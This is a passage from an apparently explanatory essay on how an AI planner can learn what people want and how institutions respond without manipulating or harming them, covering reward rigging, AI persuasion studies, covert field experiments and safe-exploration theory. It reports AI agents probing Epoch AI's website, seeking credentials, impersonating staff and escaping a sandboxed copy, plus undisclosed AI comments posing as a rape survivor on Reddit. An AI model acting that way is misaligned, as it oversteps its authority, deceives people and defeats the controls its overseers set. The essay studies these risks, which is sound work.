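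P(R | η_π, μ) = Σₕ P(*h* | π, μ) · P(R | *h*, ρ)

If the default in the hospital case is to ask B, the goal is whatever B would say. The agent may still talk to A, but only to gather evidence about B.

The repair works in theory for any learning process, but the agent has to estimate an answer that people may never give, and somebody has to choose the default. When two reviewers disagree this much, choosing the default nearly determines the goal. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that a process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, which is a problem for anyone who wants to correct a system's goal along the way.

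### When the person changes

An agent that cannot choose its reviewer may still be able to change the reviewer's mind. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), the reward function also depends on a person's "cognitive state" θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as the world. A situation is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach.

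Carroll and colleagues describe a system that can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob currently rates this at −100, but would rate it at +100 once he had become a conspiracy theorist. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, showing him the theories for three rounds yields −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and for any period longer than two rounds the best policy is to convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks pursue roughly this objective, because each click reflects the user's state at that moment.

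The system could instead use Bob's initial preferences throughout. This protects him if he starts out uninterested in conspiracies, but if he already believes in them, the system has to keep reinforcing the belief. A therapy chatbot that followed a patient's initial preferences might likewise encourage unhealthy habits of thought that he would later have questioned. Carroll and colleagues compared eight such objectives. Some rewarded undesirable influence, and others were so cautious that doing nothing was often the only optimal choice. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without having solved this problem.

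A planner's interviews are among the actions that can change θ. If they leave patients less worried about infections, and the planner judges its work by patient satisfaction, it will count the interviews as a success even if just as many patients fall ill. Counting infections avoids this mistake, but it doesn't help with questions of value, such as how much privacy patients would give up for safety, because patients' views are the only measure of those.

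### How far a system can move the people it talks to

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) measured what happens when an AI system tries to change people's minds. Its four experiments had 6,923 online participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

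Compared with a chat about a non-political subject, the AI systems moved people about 13 points towards the position, while randomly recruited members of the public moved them 4.7 points, professional canvassers 6.9 and elite competitive debaters 8.3. The debaters reached 9.7 after coaching against the AI that had beaten them. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised donations by an average of 21.3 pence per person, and professional fundraisers raised them by 6.6 pence.

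The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. It wrote 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. A review of earlier work in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also points to the amount of factual detail. Studies conflict on whether tailoring messages to the individual helps.

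Most of the change faded. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, the researchers detected no effect on a new donation either. But a health authority might ratify a plan within weeks of the interviews, when much more of the effect could remain.

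The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade them. A planner that only asks questions should have much less influence, especially if it makes few claims. An interview that opens with 300 words of background on the benefits of single rooms is closer to what Hackenburg and colleagues tested. Brevity reduces the influence only up to a point, since the restricted AI still changed people's views about as much as trained debaters did.

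### Informing, prompting and steering

Influence can be legitimate when it informs. If a patient learns from an interview that catheters can cause infections and asks to have hers removed earlier, she has a better reason for her preference than before. Withholding that fact just to keep the inquiry passive seems perverse. Still, the interview changed her preference, so it was not passive, even if the change was good. This defence also does not cover questions that influence people without informing them.

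*Informing* means giving people true and relevant facts, including facts that count against the planner's draft. *Prompting* means reminding them of something they already know or want. *Steering* means choosing the facts, wording, timing or respondent to influence the answer. A single sentence can do all three. "Would you like a single room, given that they reduce infections?" may inform patients accurately and still steer them if the planner leaves out that some patients feel lonely in single rooms.

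Respondents are poor judges of whether a planner is informing them, so someone else has to check its claims. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of inaccurate claims barely correlated with people's sense that their partner had made things up (r = 0.05). People felt they had learned just as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones, and found them about as persuasive.

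If a question acts only as a reminder, people who were asked it should differ from a randomly chosen group who were not, and they should move towards what they already favoured. If supporters and opponents all move towards the planner's draft, a reminder alone is a poor explanation.

Steering is harder to detect, but the mathematics of rigging suggests a test. An honest inquirer can't expect an answer to shift its beliefs in a particular direction, because it should already have made any shift it expects. Suppose the agent initially thinks "speed" and "thoroughness" are equally likely to be the authority's real priority. If it asks reviewer A and accepts her answer, it expects to conclude "speed" 80% of the time. That predictable shift of 30 percentage points comes from its choice of respondent.

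Reviewers could also run two copies of the planner, one with its scores for fast and thorough plans swapped, and compare whom each copy asks. Some differences would be reasonable, since different goals require different facts. It would be hard to justify one copy asking A and the other asking B the same question.

This test can miss manipulation that doesn't change the probability of each reward function. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess agent whose side depends on a coin toss. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to be rewarded if its own side loses. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, but the agent now only has to lose on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

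Later approval doesn't settle the matter either, because once Bob had been converted, he would say he was glad of it. Better evidence comes from people the planner has not yet spoken to, provided they see the whole exchange and not only its result.

### Using records instead of questions

Before asking anyone, the planner can look for an existing survey. Reading the results causes no new reaction, but the questions may not quite match what the planner needs to know, and the survey probably doesn't cover a programme the planner has only just drafted. *Research participation effects* points out that repeated data collection can alter people's behaviour, thoughts and emotions, so if a survey follows the same people for years, later answers may partly reflect the earlier rounds.

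Past choices can also substitute for asking, and are sometimes a better guide than answers. According to *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote*, a meaningful fraction of people who say they will vote do not, and a large fraction of those who say they won't vote do. The hospital's vaccination records show which nurses got vaccinated when they had to give up part of a lunch break to do it.

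However, records don't explain the choices. If only 40% of nurses had the vaccine, the reason may be the clinic's opening hours or distrust of the vaccine, which call for different plans. People can also choose only among the options they had. If a hospital has never offered a later shift, its rotas can't show who would want one. (Simulated respondents could answer such questions without anyone hearing them, at the price of a different kind of error.)

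The staff also lose something when a planner avoids all influence by never asking them questions. A nurse who is asked a question can object that it is the wrong one, and she may know of a danger that appears in no record. If the planner never asks, it will not hear from her until the plan is finished, if at all.

When existing records are not enough, the planner can ask a few short questions of people chosen by a random draw that it does not control. A sample of 100 nurses gives a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and a sample of 1,000 gives about three. If 70 of the first 100 support longer clinic hours, and the authority only needs to know whether most nurses do, the planner has no reason to ask the other 900.

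## Testing how institutions and opponents respond

Some questions are ones that nobody can answer reliably. Suppose hospitals must report their infections to a national regulator each month, and the planner wants to know what happens to a hospital that reports late. The regulator may say that it fines every offender, but it has a reason to sound strict, since it rarely has to carry out a threat that hospitals believe. If every hospital has always reported on time, there is also no past case to check. The planner could find out by getting one hospital to miss the deadline.

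### A rule that compliance never reveals

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that affect one another, has a simple model of this problem. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In the repeated version, they keep playing and remember earlier rounds. With a *discount factor* of 0.9, each round counts nine tenths as much as the one before, so getting 3 in every round is worth 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30 in total.

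Suppose the opponent either always cooperates or is "grim", cooperating until the first defection and then defecting forever. A player who always cooperates gets 30 against either type but learns nothing about which type it faces, however many rounds they play, because both respond to cooperation with cooperation.

Defecting reveals the type in the next round. Against the unconditional cooperator, the player can go on defecting and get 5 per round, worth 50. Against the grim opponent, it gets 5 once and then 1 per round, worth 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14. If *p* is the probability of facing the unconditional cooperator, the test pays when

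50*p* + 14(1 − *p*) > 30

which means *p* > 4/9. Waiting doesn't help, because more cooperation would never change *p*. A player should test in the first round or not at all.

When *p* is one half, testing is worth 32, slightly more than the 30 from cooperating. But a player who already knew the opponent's type would exploit one type and cooperate with the other, which is worth ½ × 50 + ½ × 30 = 40 on average. Hearing from a trustworthy witness to an earlier breach would therefore be worth 8 more than testing.

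How much the player loses by testing depends on the rule the player is trying to discover. Suppose the second type copies the player's previous move instead of being grim. The player can defect once, cooperate once to make amends, and then decide what to do. Against the copier, this yields 5, then 0, then 3 per round, for a total of 29.3, only 0.7 less than never testing. Against the unconditional cooperator, it yields 48.2. The test is now worthwhile if *p* is above about 4%, compared with 44% before. A player who mistakes a grim opponent for a forgiving one will therefore test far too readily.

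These figures also leave out the opponent's losses. If both players always cooperate, their payoffs total 60. Permanent defection reduces the total to 50 against the unconditional cooperator and 23 against the grim opponent, so the test lowers the total in both cases. A planner that counts only its own side's payoffs will miss this, as it missed the harm its pilot did to the care homes.

In *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems*, the computer scientists David Carmel and Shaul Markovitch (1997) built an agent for such games that learned a model of its rival and explored the rival's behaviour to exploit it later. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, it outperformed both non-adaptive agents and reinforcement-learning agents, which learn from rewards. Exploration improved its results significantly. In *How to explore your opponent's strategy (almost) optimally*, Carmel and Markovitch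 (1998) had the agent keep a probability for each of several models of the opponent, much like *p* above, and judge each action by its long-run contribution.

The opponents in the example follow a fixed rule. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017), a survey of the field, explains that early methods assumed this to avoid tracking changes, while newer ones allow for opponents that adapt. It lists safe and efficient exploration among the open problems. An institution can adapt by writing a new rule because of the test, and the planner has then learned only how the institution used to respond.

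### Flawed patches for Linux

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Contributors send in changes, called patches, which maintainers review. Two researchers at the University of Minnesota, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, wanted to know whether somebody could get a deliberately flawed patch past this review. They sent theirs in August 2020 under false identities, according to HotHardware's *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum*.

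According to a count by the news site LWN, quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, the experiment involved five patches from two fake accounts, and only three of the patches contained working flaws. Maintainers rejected all three, though not always because they had noticed the flaw. Three patches are too few to show how often such patches would succeed.

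The researchers revealed the experiment themselves. Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University* reports that their paper came out in February 2021 and that the serious trouble began in April, over a separate project at the same university. That project was meant to find bugs automatically, but its patches angered Greg Kroah-Hartman, who oversees the kernel's stable releases. He banned the entire university system from contributing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board soon said that the recent patches appeared to be in good faith. People who had taken no part in the experiment had lost their access because of it.

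Kernel developers then reviewed the university's earlier work, which included nearly 400 bug fixes submitted since 2018, about 80 times the number of patches in the experiment. The review confirmed that none of the deliberately flawed code had reached the main kernel, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*.

The foundation asked the researchers for a full account of the flawed patches and asked them to withdraw the paper, which they did. The University of Minnesota's computer science department apologised in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) for the "extra work" that its "inappropriately designed" project had caused. LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* summarised the board's recommendations, which included an internal review process for patches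 and a guide to best practices that the board would write with researchers.

Part of the question could be answered without an experiment. Kernel developers often label a bug fix with the earlier patch that introduced the bug, so anyone can use the public history to study which flaws got past reviewers. However, this history contains mostly honest mistakes and provides little evidence about flaws that somebody has tried to hide.

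### Privacy requests to website owners

In 2021, researchers at Princeton University and Radboud University in the Netherlands studied how websites handle privacy rights under European and Californian law. They emailed website owners under invented names and asked how their sites would process a request for personal data. The emails did not request any data, but some cited a section of the California Civil Code and asked for a reply within 45 days.

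Many recipients ran small sites that the Californian law did not cover. Some thought the email was the first step in a lawsuit and spent time and money consulting lawyers. By December, recipients were comparing the emails online and had linked them to the study. Jonathan Mayer, the Princeton researcher who led it, apologised. The team stopped sending emails, told recipients to ignore those they had received, and promised to delete all the responses by the end of the month, which left the study with no usable data.

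Both the wording of the emails and the sender's false identity caused alarm. A site owner who cannot tell whether an email comes from a customer, a litigant or a researcher has to prepare for a lawsuit. An email from a university address would have caused less alarm, but it would have shown how sites treat universities rather than customers.

The planner can read sites' privacy policies without contacting anyone, though a site may not do what its policy promises. California also requires businesses that handle the data of ten million or more of its residents to publish how many privacy requests they receive and how quickly they respond. These figures describe actual performance, but only large companies have to publish them.

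### Undisclosed AI comments on Reddit

r/changemyview is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there to test how persuasive they were. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. Some of the researchers' accounts claimed personal experiences, including one that posed as a survivor of rape. For some comments, a second AI model first guessed the original poster's age, gender and politics from their past posts.

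The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum's members in late April. The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the importance of the question justified it. The university's ethics commission issued a warning to the lead researcher, Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish. In a draft, they had reported that the AI comments earned deltas several times as often as human ones.

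In May, Reddit's chief executive announced that the site would use outside services to check whether users were human. The experiment probably contributed to that decision, but Reddit already had other reasons to worry about automated accounts.

Good substitutes were available in this case. OpenAI had already tested its models on posts copied from the same forum. It showed the models' replies to paid testers and never posted them on the site, as the moderators noted in their complaint. The testers could rate how persuasive a reply was, but they were not the people whose opinions it was meant to change. Later experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues measured actual changes of opinion in people who had agreed to take part.

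### The agents that probed Epoch AI

In October 2026, Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, had to deal with a test that was not meant to be about it. Epoch AI runs a set of difficult mathematics problems called FrontierMath. Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, wanted to see whether AI agents would overstep their authority when given an impossible task. It asked them to retrieve the official answers to FrontierMath problems that did not exist and repeatedly told them never to give up.

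Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in which agents probed Epoch's site and impersonated staff, and states that the agents accessed no private data. An Italian news report, TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, gives more detail. On October 20, about 40 agents began looking for administrators' credentials and private evaluation records. Epoch's staff noticed and opened a channel for the agents to write to them. In three hours, the agents sent 487 messages, some in the names of real employees, and made 36,411 requests to a decoy Epoch had set up.

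Trajectory Labs found out by reading the agents' transcripts and informed Epoch the next morning. The two organisations agreed to continue on a copy of the site, but on October 23 some agents recognised the copy and reached the real one. Further restrictions also failed. From October 26, Epoch took part in more tests knowing that the agents would have internet access, and received another 65,000 requests. Trajectory Labs suspended all the tests on November 2, according to *Niewinny asystent?* on the Polish site GeekWeek.

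Trajectory Labs, which ran the test, identified the agents as Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Epoch has not independently verified which models were involved. The site's owner could count the requests and read the messages, but could not tell from either what had sent them.

As in the attack on Hugging Face, the agents sought worthless information because their tasks were impossible, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how planners with ordinary tasks would act. However, nobody had instructed them to break in or impersonate anyone.

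The channel Epoch opened in response also tested the agents. It helped Epoch's staff understand what the agents were trying to achieve, but the agents could send the 487 messages only because it existed. The message count therefore measures how the agents behaved towards an organisation that had invited them to write.

Unlike the first test, the later ones had Epoch's consent. This did not make the agents behave better, but it meant the staff did not have to work out who was attacking them and why. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that Trajectory Labs acknowledged failing to get Epoch's authorisation beforehand and now recommends strictly isolated environments for such evaluations, even when they are not about cybersecurity.

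### What changes once a test is known

When people discover that a request was a test, they become less certain that the next one is genuine. Suppose website owners answer 60% of the privacy requests they believe are genuine, but only 10% of those they suspect are experiments. If publicity about a study leads them to suspect three requests in ten, the share they answer falls to 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%. Real customers, who had no part in the study, get fewer answers. A later researcher who measured 45% might also mistakenly attribute the drop to laziness or contempt for the law.

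Stricter screening mostly affects honest people. Suppose one patch in a hundred from some university is deliberately flawed, and a new check stops 90% of the flawed patches and 5% of the honest ones. Out of 10,000 patches, it would stop 90 flawed ones and 495 honest ones, so about 85% of the patches it stops would be honest. Maintainers may still think the check is worthwhile, since one hidden flaw could affect millions of computers.

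Access rules can outlast the suspicion that led to them. If Reddit requires users to prove they are human, the rule will also apply to people who join years after the Zurich experiment. People who depend on anonymity to discuss their health or family may decide not to post. If those people stay away, even a researcher who only reads the forum later will find a different selection of people there.

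Older data can lose value as well. Before the Zurich experiment, a delta was good evidence that one person had persuaded another. Anyone now studying human persuasion on the forum has to remove the AI comments from those months, but can remove only the ones that the researchers or Reddit have identified.

The hospital planner would face the same problem after announcing an inspection to 20 of the region's 40 hospitals. Suppose the announcement raises compliance with hygiene rules by ten percentage points. If half of the other hospitals hear about it and react the same way, the difference between the two groups is only five points, and the planner will underestimate the effect by half. The announcement also makes the hospitals' records harder to use for the planner's study of single rooms, because infections may now fall for a reason unrelated to rooms. At a minimum, the planner should record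 the date of the announcement and analyse the months before and after separately.

### The case for testing without warning

A serious argument for covert testing is that an announced test measures how people behave when they have prepared for it. In *Quantification of the Hawthorne Effect in Hand Hygiene Compliance Monitoring*, Srigley and colleagues (2014) used electronic counters to track how often hospital staff used soap and hand-rub dispensers. Staff used them about three times as often when an auditor was in sight. A hospital board relying on the auditors' figures would have greatly overestimated how often staff cleaned their hands.

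An announced test for discrimination would be nearly useless, because employers who knew about it could treat every applicant alike until it was over. Researchers instead use *audit studies*, in which they send out applications or requests that differ only in a detail such as the applicant's name. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with typically white names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, and those with typically Black names 6.45% of the time.

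Researchers who use the method disagree about how much deception it needs. Riach and Rich (2004), in *Deceptive Field Experiments of Discrimination*, defend the deception, arguing that discrimination does great harm, the people responsible conceal it, and researchers can keep the inconvenience small. Landgrave (2020), in *Can We Reduce Deception in Elite Field Experiments?*, objects that audits of politicians deceive them about who is writing and why, and give their offices unnecessary work. His own experiment with the offices of US state legislators used less deception and still found discrimination against Hispanic people.

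The defence is convincing for the résumés because employers read applications every day and could discard these without consequence. It is much weaker for an email that looks like a legal threat, or for a flawed patch to software that other people depend on. An AI planner could also take up far more of other people's time, because it can write a million requests almost as easily as a hundred. If an employer spends two minutes on each résumé, 5,000 of them take about 170 hours of employers' time, and a million would take more than 33,000 hours.

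An organisation can also agree to be tested at some point during the year without knowing when. Many companies do this with fake phishing emails, which check whether staff will click on a suspicious link. Nobody can prepare for a particular day, though staff who know about the programme may be more careful all year. This works for a hospital or a software project that has somebody who can agree on its behalf. It doesn't work for thousands of unconnected website owners. (Whether such agreement is enough is a question for research-ethics rules.)

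### Learning from other people's breaches

To find out whether the regulator fines hospitals for late infection reports, the planner should first look for hospitals that have already missed the deadline (witnesses, in the game's terms). The regulator's published decisions may show whether it fined them, and reading those decisions provokes no reaction.

This substitute is slow when breaches are rare. If 40 hospitals report every month and 1% of reports are late, the region produces about five late reports a year, so collecting 30 cases takes more than six years. Records from other regions would shorten the wait if the same regulator treats late reports there the same way.

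The hospitals that reported late may also differ from a hospital that would report late on purpose. A regulator might forgive a hospital whose computers had failed but punish one that had decided to wait. The planner can check this if the regulator gave reasons for its decisions. If it didn't, the planner can still report the range of past penalties. If even the heaviest of them would not change the plan, the planner has no reason to test the regulator.

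## Physical experiments and irreversible exploration

Some physical experiments cause harm that can't be undone. A trial treatment can kill a patient, and a test on one ward can breed a drug-resistant strain that becomes established in the region's hospitals. By contrast, a hospital that annoys its regulator by deliberately filing a report late can apologise and file on time from then on.

*Exploration* means taking an action that does not look best, given what the planner knows, in order to learn what it does. A planner sometimes has to explore because observation alone cannot answer some causal questions. A *trap* is a state from which no later action can recover what was lost.

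### Traps and ergodicity

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that it has no traps and an agent can get from any state to any other if it acts suitably. This holds in practice for a video game that restarts after every death, but not for a hospital ward, where a patient's death is permanent.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, argue that assuming ergodicity is more dangerous than most simplifications. An algorithm that assumes noise follows a bell curve usually does only slightly worse when the noise has another shape, but one that wrongly assumes ergodicity may fail catastrophically because it has no reason to avoid catastrophe.

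### The theorem about curiosity

Cohen, Catt and Hutter asked what happens when an agent must learn to act well in any environment at all. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, the gap

V\*(h) − V^π(h)

shrinks to zero with probability 1 as the history *h* of its actions and observations gets longer. V\* is the future reward that the best possible behaviour would earn from this point on, and V^π is the reward the agent can expect from its own behaviour. Later rewards count for less. This is a modest demand, since it compares the agent only with what is still possible. An agent in a trap meets it perfectly, because nothing else it could do there would be any better.

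The theorem also needs an assumption about the real environment, which Cohen and colleagues call "No Heaven", that rules out worlds where the agent's prospects get ever closer to the maximum possible reward. Under that assumption, for any event, with probability 1 either the event happens or the agent loses access to it. "Access" means that some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed routine of *k* steps would bring about the event with probability at least ε.

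The proof has two parts. Suppose the agent has pulled a certain lever nine times without benefit and never pulls it again, although it keeps getting the chance. A second environment could be identical except that the tenth pull starts maximal rewards for ever. Because the agent never makes that pull, it observes the same things in both environments and behaves the same way. In the second, its rewards stay below the best policy's by a margin that doesn't shrink, which breaks the guarantee. An agent that meets the guarantee must therefore make the tenth pull. The same argument applies to the eleventh pull, and to every other routine in every recurring situation, so the agent must try everything infinitely often.

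If each attempt at a routine destroys an agent with probability at least ε, the agent's chance of surviving *n* separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls to zero as *n* grows.

The agent can avoid destruction only by losing the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent "incapacitated" because any agent with ordinary powers in the real world could find some way to destroy itself. They mention that mental hospitals regard even a pen as giving a person that power. The word would not fit a chess program, which never had the ability. They also prove a slightly weaker result for agents that become optimal only on average.

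One could object that the second environment is absurd. Nobody expects a lever to do nothing nine times and then open paradise, so a sensible agent would give the idea a tiny probability and move on. Cohen and colleagues agree that this is sensible. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and deciding not to test it. In one of their examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while a second action gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 after it, if the date ever comes. At the start, trying the second action once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failed attempt at step 100, another is worth at most about 0.455, so a Bayesian agent gives up and never learns whether it is missing a larger reward.

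The theorem shows that a designer can't guarantee both that an agent will eventually find the best behaviour in every possible world and that it will stay alive and capable in a dangerous one. It doesn't show that every agent that explores will destroy itself. A health authority that wants fewer infections doesn't need the first guarantee, but it should worry about a planner whose training rewards thoroughness without limit.

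### A 1% risk each time

The theorem also does not specify when the disaster will occur, and the timing matters. Suppose, for illustration, that each exploration carries a 1% risk of a trap. A planner that explores daily has a 37% chance of avoiding a trap for 100 days and less than a 3% chance of avoiding one for a year, so it has to explore less and less often.

Let it explore on day *t* with probability 1/*t*: certainly on day 1, half the time on day 2, and one time in a hundred on day 100. Its chance of avoiding a trap until day *N* is

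(1 − 0.01/1) × (1 − 0.01/2) × … × (1 − 0.01/*N*)

which is close to *N* to the power −0.01. That tends to zero, as the theorem would lead one to expect, but extremely slowly. With probability 1/*t*² instead, the product never falls below 98%.

| Chance of exploring on day *t* | Expected explorations in a million days, without traps | Chance of no trap in a million days | Chance of never hitting a trap |
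|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 0 |
| 1/*t* | 14.4 | 87% | 0 |
| 1/*t*² | 1.6 | 98% | 98% |

On the 1/*t* schedule, the chance of having avoided a trap drops to one half only after roughly 10³⁰ days, whereas the universe is about 5 × 10¹² days old. Because "eventually" can mean a very long time, using the theorem to predict what will happen to a real system requires knowing the risk per attempt and the rate of attempts.

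Half of all planners that follow the safer schedule never explore again after the first day, and the expected number of explorations after day 100 is about 0.01, so they will almost certainly never learn what they have not learned by then. The 1/*t* schedule can also miss rare events. If a fault in the hospital's water system appears only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the expected number of explorations on those days is ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, which never exceeds one however long the planner runs. Cohen and colleagues use the same point about rare events to explain why simple exploration schedules fail in general environments.

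The example considers only one planner. If 100 regions each run a planner and each planner explores once, the chance that at least one hits a trap is 63%. A ruined ward harms only the region that explored, but a resistant strain that spreads also harms the 99 regions that didn't run that experiment.

The example also assumes that someone knows the 1% figure. Usually, the planner would be exploring partly to learn how large the risk is.

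### Exploring with a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose leaving exploration to a mentor who already knows how to avoid traps. Their agent, Mentee, mostly follows its own best guess, but hands control to the mentor with a probability that rises with how much it expects to learn. Its initial uncertainty is finite, which limits how much it can learn, so the handovers become rarer. In the long run, it earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

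Mentee was tested on a ten-by-ten grid with hidden traps. Its mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of its steps and did better than both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. But Mentee is safe only while exploring, and can still walk into a trap when following its own best guess.

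Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, close part of that gap. They begin with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell", in which an agent faces two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell which is which from anything it observes beforehand, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result without outside help, which their agent gets by asking for it.

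1. It works out which action it would take by default, given what the mentor has shown it so far.
2. It looks for the most similar earlier situation in which it asked the mentor and the mentor chose that same action.
3. If that situation is close enough, it takes the action.
4. If not, it asks the mentor, does what the mentor would do, and remembers the answer.

The agent also occasionally asks the mentor for help at random to keep its defaults up to date. Plaut and colleagues prove that over *T* steps, both the agent's total shortfall compared with the mentor and the number of questions it asks grow more slowly than *T*, so both tend to zero per step. The agent needs no prior knowledge of the environment and cannot restart.

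The proof depends on *local generalisation*, the assumption that if advice was right in one situation, the harm it can do in another grows at most in proportion to the distance between the two. If a doctor chose a dose for a patient of 70 kilos, the same dose should be nearly right for one of 71. The assumption fails if the second patient has an allergy that the description of the situation leaves out.

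The rate of improvement depends on *n*, how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. The bounds grow like *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). Leaving aside constants, a million steps gives about 32,000 questions for *n* = 1. For *n* = 10 it gives more than 530,000, so the agent would be asking a question at about every second step. A hospital ward has far more than ten relevant features. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It also requires a perfect measure of similarity, and finding one is comparable to the unsolved problem of reliably detecting unfamiliar situations.

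The mentor only has to show what she would do. She doesn't need to be the best in her field, explain her choice or foresee what the agent's alternative would have led to. But the guarantee is relative to her, so if she would walk into a trap, the agent can follow her without violating any theorem.

This is a serious limit for a planner that knows more than the people it asks. Suppose the hospital planner has read most of the microbiology literature and proposes to put a virus that kills bacteria into the hospital's pipes. Nothing in its experience resembles this, so it asks the infection-control doctor. If she would go on using chlorine, the planner uses chlorine, which is safe enough but teaches it nothing more about the virus. If she agrees because she trusts the planner, her answer only repeats the planner's own opinion. The theorem holds in both cases, but in neither has anyone with independent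 knowledge judged the experiment.

Later work moves this limit without removing it. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, remove the mentor and let the agent decline to act, at no gain and no loss. The agent acts only when a situation is close enough to familiar ones that a mistake could not be catastrophic. They also prove that this cannot always work. Suppose the agent will face 1,000 situations, each 1,000 units from anything familiar, in one of two equally likely worlds. Acting always gains 1 in the first world and always loses 999 in the second. Compared with the best behaviour, the expected loss is about 500 whether the agent tries once or never tries. It can't wait to find out which world it is in, because declining teaches it nothing.

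*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) also uses mentors. Its agent always receives rewards between 0 and 1, but starts out believing that a reward of −*L* is possible, where *L* is large. Once the agent is used to good rewards, it has little to gain and a lot to lose from trying something new. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value drops to −1 or below. If *L* is 999, a 0.2% chance of receiving −999 for ever is enough to trigger this. The mentor needs to know only one safe thing to do and doesn't have to recognise every dangerous one. If *L* is large enough, the agent will never be the first to cause, on its own initiative, an event that a short computer program could describe, so a catastrophe of that kind can't happen unless a mentor causes it first.

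However, the agent treats good and bad surprises alike. Ebtekar and Cohen concede that it can't reach outcomes that would take more skill than its mentors have. It might also build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor could be powerless to stop. The agent in their proofs can't be computed, so their results apply to an ideal that engineers would have to approximate.

### Trinity and the burning atmosphere

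Sometimes a question can be answered without running the dangerous experiment. Before the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test in New Mexico on July 16, 1945, physicists working on the bomb considered whether its heat could fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If each fusion released enough energy to set off the next, the reaction would spread through the atmosphere. That would be a trap in the strictest sense, and if a small trial could start the reaction, no small trial could have safely ruled it out.

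They settled the question by calculation. According to Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, the physicist Hans Bethe recalled in 1991 that Edward Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, who showed that ignition was "incredibly impossible". Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the analysis in a 1946 report, a year after the test, so the surviving argument may be more complete than the one people had at the test site.

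The report compares the rate at which fusion adds energy to the hot air with the rate at which fast-moving electrons radiate it away. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists assumed that they fuse about as often as their size allows, and made similarly pessimistic assumptions about other uncertainties. Even then, according to the passage quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the losses exceed the gains at every temperature.

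The margin was smaller at the most extreme temperatures considered, where losses were only about 1.6 times gains. But heating enough air to such a temperature would have taken more than a million kilograms of perfectly efficient fission fuel, and the Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. The report still recommends further work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. At the test, the flash lasted longer than expected, which made James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, briefly wonder whether the atmosphere had caught fire.

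The method deserves more trust than the harmless outcome, since a lucky gamble would have ended the same way. An upper bound on a danger can hold even when much is unknown, provided that the experimenter assumes the worst about every unknown. Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, shows the risk of not doing so. Its designers expected a yield of about six megatons and got 15, largely because they had treated one form of lithium in the fuel as practically inert. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

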